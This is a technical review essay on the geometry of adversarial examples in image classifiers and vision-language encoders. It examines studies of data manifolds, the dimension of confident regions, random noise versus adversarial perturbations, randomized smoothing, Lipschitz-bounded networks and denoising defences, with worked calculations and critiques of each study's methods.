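Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, argue that the off-manifold components of a perturbation transfer poorly because the decision boundaries of different networks agree better near the data manifold than away from it. Suppressing those components improved transfer for ten existing attacks in tests on 12 target networks. However, they approximated the manifold with operations such as resizing, reducing the number of brightness levels and denoising. These remove fine detail whether or not it is off-manifold, so the experiment may show only that coarser perturbations transfer better.

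*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "off-manifold" in yet another sense, for vision-language models. These models convert images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue that an attack pushes an image's embedding away from those of clean images. They prove, under assumptions about how the clean embeddings spread, that the attack increases the embedding's expected distance from a random clean one. Detectors based on such distances reliably identified adversarial images across several models, including when the attacker took the detector into account.

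The manifold here consists of embeddings, not images. A perturbation can move the embedding a long way while the image stays on the data manifold. The image can also leave the data manifold without the embedding moving to first order, if the perturbation is in the kernel of the embedding map. Greater distance from clean embeddings doesn't prove that an embedding has left their manifold either, because a point moving outwards along a line gets farther from most other points on the line while staying on it.

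## How far a classifier's confident regions extend

An adversarial perturbation can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog "cat" because the classifier's "cat" region of input space comes very close to that photograph. Salvatore and colleagues argue that this happens because the region for every class extends through almost all of input space, so any image is close to every region.

They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. In spite of its name, this set is neither a data manifold nor a leaf. It combines many exact level sets, and most of the images in it may be far off the data manifold. To sample it, they repeat the following procedure:

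1. Draw an image of static, with every pixel value chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Take a small step along the gradient of the class's log-probability.
3. Move any pixel value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of the range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability exceeds 0.9, and keep the resulting image.

### Two measures of dimension

They describe the samples with two numbers. One is the participation ratio, which is close to n if the samples vary equally in all n directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction.

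The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses the distances r_1 and r_2 from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the samples lie on a d-dimensional manifold and are dense enough, r_2/r_1 exceeds a number μ with probability μ^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.0014 in 500. Because the method underestimates high dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues present the large estimates as lower bounds.

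The table compares the networks' regions with natural images of the same classes. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so its regions contain the images that score at least 0.6 for a given prompt. For ImageNet, the threshold was a probability of 0.8.

| Network | Input dimension | Participation ratio: region | Participation ratio: natural images | Two-neighbour estimate: region | Two-neighbour estimate: natural images |
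| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 | at least 412 | 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |

For full-size images, the region for a CLIP prompt of random letters had practically the same dimensions as the regions for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both kinds of prompt looked like static.

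Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. The attacks here could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions. In the most robust ones, the participation ratio was about 250 and the two-neighbour estimate about 150. ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

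The decline is far from proportional. One network had a robust accuracy of 43%, but its participation ratios still ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and its samples were unrecognisable. Recognisable samples appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for their lowest-dimensional classes. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, these classes were horses, dogs and deer, with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

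### The ellipsoid model

To explain why dimension should matter, Salvatore and colleagues model a region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the cube of possible images. If D is the input dimension and R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

The first term measures distance perpendicular to the ellipsoid's directions, and the second measures the distance left along those directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface. For CIFAR-10, the semi-axes are drawn uniformly between 6 and 30, which makes R about 19.3. With d = 10, the first term is 3,062/6, or about 510, and the second is zero. With d = 3,072, the first term is zero and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11.

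Salvatore and colleagues give about 50 for the full-dimensional case. The formula gives 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere of radius R. Solving for the nearest point on an ellipsoid with these unequal axes gives about 52, so their figure is correct for the ellipsoid and the formula is a poor approximation in this case.

The distance falls in this model because every added direction has a semi-axis of at least 6, while the cube is only 1 unit wide. The participation ratio measures how evenly a set spreads over directions, not how far it extends. For example, a full-dimensional ball of radius 0.1 has the highest possible participation ratio, 3,072, but by the same formula its expected squared distance from a random image is about 507, almost the same as for the ten-dimensional ellipsoid.

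The model also doesn't account for distances as small as adversarial ones. A change of 8/255 in every pixel value has a squared length of only 3, compared with 52 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the measured squared distances reached about 600, but the formula can't exceed D/6 = 512. Gradient ascent doesn't take the shortest route, so the measured values are upper bounds on the true distances.

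### What the samples inherit from the noise

The probability of a class is a continuous function of the image. If it is above 0.9 at some image inside the cube, it is also above 0.9 throughout a small ball around that image. The region therefore has the full dimension n for every network, including the most robust, if it isn't empty. The figures of 3,060 and 250 describe the spread of the samples, not the dimension of the region.

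The set of images that people would call cats is also n-dimensional, because a photograph of a cat with imperceptible noise added still looks like a cat. The study compares everything that gradient ascent can find for the classifier with a collection of natural photographs, which is much narrower than the set of images people would label the same way.

The spread of the samples depends on where the ascent starts. If it started from uniformly grey images that differ only in brightness, the samples would form a one-parameter family for any network. Starting from static tends to spread the samples in all directions, because static itself varies equally in all directions and a sample stays close to its original static if the network becomes confident after a small change.

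As a baseline, N samples of static that no network has altered have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, the number used in the CIFAR-10 experiment, this is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for full-size images. The standard networks' figures are nearly the same, at about 3,060 and over 130,000. CLIP's figure for full-size images is about 3% above the baseline.

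The two-neighbour estimate has a similar baseline. The squared distances from one static image to the others are roughly normal, with mean D/6 and variance D/30. Among a million images, the nearest is about 4.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the second-nearest is about a fifth of a standard deviation further away. These distances give estimates of roughly 450 for CIFAR-10 and 3,460 for full-size images, close to the reported lower bounds of 500 and 3,450. This agreement also explains why the random letters and the bedroom prompt gave the same result.

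Two other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this explanation. For standard networks, the variances along the principal directions cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of a uniformly distributed pixel value (1/12, or 0.083). The samples have equal power at all spatial frequencies, as static does, whereas natural images have much more power at low frequencies.

The measured dimension therefore depends partly on the distance travelled. Suppose the ascent adds variation in only ten directions to static the size of a CIFAR-10 image. The participation ratio is about 3,058 if the added variance totals 1, about 900 if it totals 25, and about 40 if it totals 256, which is as much as the static itself. A network that requires larger changes will tend to have a lower measured dimension for this reason alone. Salvatore and colleagues treat the fall in distance with rising dimension as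 a separate confirmation of their hypothesis, but their sampling method would produce much of that relation anyway.

On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio levelled off as the number of samples approached a million. The two-neighbour estimate kept growing with the logarithm of the sample size, but the ranking of the networks didn't change. These results show that the sample was large enough to rank the networks, but not that another way of sampling would give the same ranking.

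### A different measurement with the opposite trend

In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, which shares two authors with the 2026 study, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured confident regions starting from photographs rather than static. They began at a training photograph of a class other than the target, chose a random flat subspace of dimension k through it, and searched within that subspace for an image to which the network gave a 50% probability of being in the target class.

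Two flat subspaces of D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. So if the search first succeeds reliably at dimension k, the region behaves like a flat subspace of dimension D − k. For curved regions, Fort and colleagues justify the method with a theorem by Yehoram Gordon, which replaces dimension with a measure of how wide the region looks from the starting image. This measure is low for a small, distant ball, even though the ball is full-dimensional.

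On CIFAR-10, the confident regions of a well-trained network had effective dimensions above 3,000, out of 3,072 input dimensions. The claim that these regions are very extensive therefore doesn't depend on starting from images of random noise.

However, among ordinary networks of 11 widths, each trained from 15 random starting points, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and did better on a benchmark that includes 15 kinds of image corruption. More training data raised the dimension, while training on random labels lowered it. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

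Fort and colleagues studied corruptions, not attacks, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they show that a large "cat" region makes it easier to push a dog image into it, but may also leave cat images farther from the boundary. Salvatore and colleagues' argument includes only the first effect.

The two studies also differ on natural images. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, while the later study reports about 10. If 260 were correct, the most robust networks would already match natural images. But that figure is inconsistent with Fort and colleagues' own finding that about 98 principal directions contain 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to 98/0.9², or about 121. The later figure is therefore more credible.

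### What survives

As a check on their distance measurements, Salvatore and colleagues (2026) repeated the gradient ascent towards "truck", starting from photographs of other classes instead of static. Across the networks, the distances from photographs correlated strongly with those from static and were slightly shorter. Gradient ascent therefore also has to travel further in more robust networks when it starts from photographs.

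This is close to what robustness means, since a network is robust if short perturbations don't change its answer. Confidence may also account for part of the difference. Standard networks often give test images probabilities of 95% or more, but robust networks give only 60% to 70% to the images they classify correctly. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore higher than the confidence a robust network usually reaches on real photographs. Setting each network's threshold at its typical confidence on test images would make the comparison fairer.

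CLIP's threshold of 0.6 has a similar problem. Photographs typically score only about 0.3 against short, general prompts, and static scores about 0.25. The region above 0.6 therefore excludes typical photographs of what the prompt describes.

The recognisable horses, dogs and deer are harder to dismiss, because those ascents also began from static. For some classes, the most robust networks' gradients lead towards shapes that people recognise. This agrees with Srinivas and colleagues' finding that the gradients of moderately robust networks resemble the score of a diffusion model. The samples' resemblance to natural images is still limited, since their main directions of variation matched those of natural images only slightly better than chance.

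### Whether robustness requires matching dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is impossible unless the dimensions of machine and human concepts match. They call the present gap "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They regard adversarial examples as a warm-up problem for AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act on human intentions. They warn that good behaviour over all possible images and texts may be even harder to achieve. The link to alignment is an analogy, as their experiments cover only image classification and image–text matching.

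Robustness doesn't logically require matching dimensions. A classifier could give the correct label with high confidence everywhere within the permitted distance of a natural image, and label nearly everything else "cat". If images of different classes are far enough apart, no permitted perturbation can fool this classifier, yet its "cat" region fills almost the entire cube and has a participation ratio close to n. The experiments can support at most the weaker claim that current training methods tend to change robustness and the spread of these samples together.

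*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) also measures robustness by how close the data lie to class boundaries, rather than by how far the classes' regions extend. The escape energy φ(x) of a point x on the data manifold is the size of the smallest perturbation that takes x to the boundary of its correct class. The vulnerable share at budget δ is the proportion of the data with φ(x) ≤ δ. Two classifiers with the same boundaries near the data can therefore have the same vulnerable share, even if one labels all static "cat" and the other divides it among ten classes.

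Dimension does play a part in this theory, but it isn't the dimension of the confident region. When the budget rises by a small amount t, the newly vulnerable share grows in proportion to t^γ, where

γ = (m − d)/β.

Here m is the dimension of the data manifold, d is the number of directions along it in which φ doesn't change to first order, and β describes how φ rises in the other directions. At an ordinary part of the boundary, d = m − 1 and β = 1, so doubling t doubles the newly vulnerable share. If the vulnerability spreads from isolated points of a 20-dimensional manifold, with d = 0 and β = 1, doubling t multiplies that share by about a million.

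Huang also distinguishes the shortest escape from the route an attack finds. How quickly an attack nears the boundary depends on the angle between its direction and the direction in which the remaining distance falls fastest, so it can travel a long way even when the boundary is near. The same applies to the ascent used by Salvatore and colleagues. They left out networks with misleading gradients, and for two combinations of network and class their ascent never reached the threshold. The long distances they measured in robust networks may therefore partly reflect an inefficient search.

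Huang presents the theory without experiments, so it can't confirm or refute the trend across the 18 networks. It does qualify the explanation of that trend, because a confident region's extent affects robustness only where the region comes close to the data.

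## What random noise does

Random noise rarely moves an image towards the places where another class's region is close to it. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. The squared length of the noise is about nσ², spread evenly over all directions, so on average a fraction m/n of it lies in any given m-dimensional subspace.

The expected share of the noise in the sensitive subspace D_x is therefore at most (C − 1)/n, which is 1.1% for MNIST, 0.3% for CIFAR-10 and 0.7% for ImageNet. The rest is in kernel directions, so random noise is almost entirely off-leaf. On MNIST, the chance that D_x contains more than three times its average share is below 2%, by a lemma that Fawzi and colleagues use.

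Noise is also mostly off-manifold in the data-based sense. Even if the MNIST digits form a manifold of 152 dimensions, the highest diffusion-based estimate, an average of 81% of the noise's squared length is perpendicular to it.

The part of the noise in D_x can be harmful even if it is a small share of the total. Its length is about σ√(C − 1), or 3σ for ten classes. Adding pixels makes the total noise longer but doesn't change the length of this part.

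### How long noise has to be

The linear classifier in 10,001 dimensions, with weights w = (1, 0.1, ..., 0.1), gives the point (+1, 0, ..., 0) a score of 1, and the point is 0.0995 from the boundary. Independent Gaussian noise u with standard deviation σ in each coordinate changes the score by wᵀu, which is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖ = σ√101. This standard deviation reaches 1, the change needed to get to the boundary, when σ = 0.0995. The noise then has a typical length of 0.0995 × √10,001, or about 9.95, which is 100 times the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation.

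Even at that length, noise causes an error only 16% of the time, because half of all noise vectors raise the score and many others lower it too little to cause an error.

| σ | Typical length of the noise | Length relative to the adversarial perturbation | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 2.0 | 20 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.043 | 4.3 | 43 | 1% |
| 0.0995 | 9.95 | 100 | 16% |
| 1 | 100 | 1,005 | 46% |

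The factor of 100 is √n, as in the result of Fawzi and colleagues for affine classifiers. They also studied semi-random noise, where an attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace of dimension m. Projecting w onto this subspace keeps about m/n of its squared length, so the distance to the boundary within it is larger by a factor of √(n/m). If the subspace has a hundredth of the input dimensions, the attacker can still cross the boundary with a perturbation only ten times as long as the shortest one.

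The result also holds for curved boundaries if the boundary's radius of curvature is at least 5n/m times the image's distance from it. For a single random direction on MNIST, that is nearly 4,000 times the distance. A ReLU network's boundary can have creases, where the radius is zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover such networks.

The experiments are better evidence for real networks. In four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the average distance to the boundary within random subspaces was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. The smallest subspaces had n/100 dimensions, about 1,500 for ImageNet, so this test didn't include noise in a single random direction.

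### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry in reverse. If a linear classifier errs on a share μ of noisy copies of an image, the distance from the image to the nearest error is

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a typical length of 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

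They tested the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's linear prediction. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the poodle region, and the attack reached it at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong class found a much closer error, at 0.024.

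For an error region of any shape, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most the formula's value, −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), because a half-space is the region that stays farthest from typical noisy images at a given error rate. This bound applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image, which could have a small error-free ball around it. Ford and colleagues found such an exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network, which resisted small perturbations but was no better at classifying noisy images.

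### Walking along the kernel

Grementieri and Fioresi moved off the leaf from MNIST digits by projecting the same random direction onto the current kernel before each step, so the distance from the original digit grew steadily. The images turned into noise, but the partly trained network still assigned high confidence to the original class, much further from the digit than a first-order argument can justify.

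The projection removes about 1.1% of the direction's squared length, which turns the direction by only about six degrees. The walk therefore looks much like adding more and more of one fixed noise pattern. Measuring how much the projection contributes to the stable prediction would require repeating the walk without it. Grementieri and Fioresi don't report this comparison, the step length or the total distance.

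### Where the linear prediction fails

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the Jacobian's prediction holds in image encoders, the networks that convert an image into an embedding. They moved 1,000 ImageNet photographs in straight lines through input space and compared the resulting change in the embedding with the Jacobian's prediction. They recorded the distance at which either the mean squared length of the change or its direction deviated from the prediction by more than 10%.

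Distances here are in grey levels. One grey level is a root-mean-square change of 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel value, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Along random directions, the median distance over which the linear prediction held ranged from 0.05 grey levels for CLIP to 0.31 for DINOv2, an encoder trained without labels. Saving an image in an ordinary file rounds brightness to whole grey levels, which causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels. For most of the encoders, that error is larger than the distance over which the linear prediction holds.

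The Jacobian predicts no change in the embedding along kernel directions, but for most photographs a perturbation of about one grey level was enough to move the embedding as much as predicted for a random direction.

The prediction failed even sooner along the most sensitive direction, where the embedding moved much less than predicted. This failure also affects attacks such as DeepFool, which steps to the linearised classifier's boundary. DeepFool's first step changed the label in only 8.5% to 39.4% of images.

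Ford and colleagues' formula succeeds with noise of σ = 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, despite these short distances, because it requires only a nearly flat boundary, even if the score changes nonlinearly. For example, replacing the linear score wᵀx by its cube leaves the boundary exactly where it was, but the linear prediction of the score then fails quickly.

### Why the two results are compatible

Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a straight line, whereas Grementieri and Fioresi corrected their direction before every step. A fixed direction is certain to lie in the kernel only at the starting point. As the sensitive subspace turns along the line, the direction becomes like any other random direction, with about (C − 1)/n of its squared length in that subspace. Grementieri and Fioresi's correction removes this part before each step. In the limit of very small steps, their path would follow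 a level set wherever the level set continues, so the probabilities would stay constant over any distance.

The two experiments also measured different outputs. If a classifier computes its logits from the embedding with a linear layer, any kernel direction of the embedding is also a kernel direction of G(x). But the embedding can change without much effect on the probabilities. If the top logit of a two-class network is 20 above the other, the top class has probability 0.999999998, and reducing the gap to 15 only lowers this to 0.9999997. Szymkowiak and colleagues also observed only a small change along kernel directions in absolute terms. To first order, a step along the most sensitive direction moves the embedding 130 to 220 times as far as a random step of the same length.

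The networks also differ in how long they were trained. Szymkowiak and colleagues followed a ConvNeXt network through 128 passes over ImageNet. Its linear prediction held for input changes of more than 13 grey levels early in the first pass, but only 1.4 at the end of that pass and 0.17 at the end of training. Grementieri and Fioresi's small network had made only ten passes over MNIST, so its linear prediction may have held for larger changes.

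*Neural Expansion* (2026) tested a linear approximation on another small MNIST network. Along the network's less sensitive directions, the cosine similarity between the approximation and the true internal representation stayed above 0.95 up to a distance of 1.2. This is an easier test than that of Szymkowiak and colleagues, because it compares whole representations rather than only the changes in them. The label stayed the same up to an average distance of 11.5. The unit of distance is unclear, but if it is the same for both figures, the label stayed the same for about ten times the distance over which the approximation stayed that close.

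So the walk and the encoder measurements can both be right. But the MNIST network's confidence far from the original digit isn't evidence that the first-order description at that digit still holds that far away.

### Training with noise

Adding noise to the training images while keeping their labels makes a network less sensitive. Averaged over small noise, the first-order change in the loss is zero, and the second-order change is ½σ² times the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For a ReLU classifier with the usual loss −log p_y, that matrix is G(x) inside a linear region. Training with noise thus adds the penalty

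½σ² tr G(x),

which grows with the squared lengths of the gradients g_i. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits Christopher Bishop with proving in 1995 that noise and a penalty on the Jacobian are essentially equivalent, under a similar second-order approximation.

In the 10,001-dimensional example, the squared gradient length is 101, and the off-manifold weights contribute 100 of it. The penalty therefore mostly discourages sensitivity to off-manifold directions. If training reduced those weights to zero, the distance to the boundary would increase from 0.0995 to 1.

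Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025), in *Staying on the Manifold*, instead restrict the noise to the data manifold or its tangent space, because they consider most ordinary noisy samples uninformative. This improved generalisation on highly curved surfaces in three-dimensional space. But they prove that tangent noise penalises only the tangential part of the gradient. In the linear example, it would penalise the useful weight on x_1 but not the other 10,000 weights, so it would not protect against off-manifold perturbations.

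The penalty describes the effect of noise only when the noise is weak. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15, or 38 grey levels, which moves images far beyond the distances at which Szymkowiak and colleagues found linear predictions to hold. Such training teaches the network to classify noisy images directly, but this generalises imperfectly. With this noise added, the network classified 99.9% of training images correctly but only 77.5% of test images.

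Networks that are robust to noise also aren't necessarily robust to other changes to an image. On ImageNet, training with noise raised a network's accuracy on noisy images from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered its accuracy on images with artificial fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on images with altered contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. Training with noise made networks moderately more robust to adversarial perturbations, though less so than adversarial training did.

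### Randomized smoothing

At prediction time, randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent label. The method guarantees that no perturbation within a certain radius of the image can change this label. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) attributes the guarantee to 2019 work by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose the network gives a label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half. Moving the image changes this share, and it falls fastest if the label's region is a half-space and the image moves straight towards the boundary. Even then, the share stays above one half for any distance below

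σ Φ⁻¹(p).

This is Ford and colleagues' formula with p = 1 − μ. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The guarantee can hold even when smoothing leaves the boundary where it was. A linear two-class classifier makes exactly the same decisions after smoothing, because the noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score. In the 10,001-dimensional example, the formula gives 0.0995, the same distance to the boundary as before smoothing. Smoothing can override a thin region of errors near an image, but it can't remove a flat boundary's tilt towards the data.

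The network must also classify noisy images well. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 results for an earlier method that uses uniform noise and measures perturbations by the sum of the absolute pixel changes. With a network trained on noisy images, 69.8% of test images had a correct label guaranteed to hold within a radius of at least 0.5, and 29.2% within a radius of at least 3. With an ordinary network, both figures were about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

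Nobody can compute p exactly, so smoothing estimates it by sampling, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.999 takes about 6,900 runs of the network on noisy copies of a single image, all giving the same label. That gives a radius of 3.1σ, and even 100,000 runs with the same label would raise it only to 3.8σ. Larger radii require stronger noise, which eventually hides the object.

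*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that linearises the network around each image. This makes certification nearly ten times as fast and increases the share of images with a guarantee. Smoothing with σ = 0.25 uses noise of 64 grey levels, and the findings of Szymkowiak and colleagues raise doubts about linearising the network at that noise level, although training on noise may make a network closer to linear.

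*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) limits how fast the network's output can change, which gives a guarantee without sampling. If a two-class score of size s changes by at most K per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than s/K can change its sign. In the linear example, K is √101 and the guaranteed radius is again 0.0995. For deep networks, the known values of K are often far too large, so Hu and colleagues build their networks from operations that preserve distances. They scaled these networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved on earlier networks of this type by up to 8% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.

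### Denoising towards the data manifold

A denoiser that moves an input to the nearest point of the data manifold removes the off-manifold part of a perturbation before the input reaches the classifier. In the linear example, the shortest adversarial perturbation lowers the score from 1 to 0. Projecting the perturbed point onto the first axis removes 99% of the perturbation's squared length and restores the score to 0.99. The denoiser can't undo a change along the manifold, and if a perturbation takes the input closer to another class's manifold, the denoiser may move the input there.

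*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) approximates such a denoiser with a bilateral filter, which preserves edges by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar brightness. Both in training and in use, the method adds Gaussian noise to the image and then filters it. According to the paper's theory, the two steps complement each other because noise protects against thin regions of errors and filtering protects against errors some distance away from the image.

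The table shows their results for a small CIFAR-10 network. The attacks in the third column change each pixel value by up to about 8/255. Those in the last column also average over many draws of the noise, so the noise is less likely to mislead the attacker.

| Preprocessing | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy under attack with averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
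| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The combination gains more than the sum of the two separate gains, but it loses about half of its benefit when attacks average over the noise. The pattern was similar when Stalder and colleagues added the preprocessing to an adversarially trained network. Accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose from 58.28% to 67.24%, but only to 62.36% when the attacks averaged over the noise. Accuracy without an attack fell by about one percentage point.

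A neural denoiser can approximate the data manifold better than a simple filter, but it takes more computation, and Stalder and colleagues point out that attackers can fool the denoiser too. Several earlier defences that compressed, filtered or denoised ImageNet pictures only appeared to work. Researchers showed that these defences merely made the gradients useless to attackers. Ford and colleagues later found that none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so a test with random noise would have exposed the problem without any attack.
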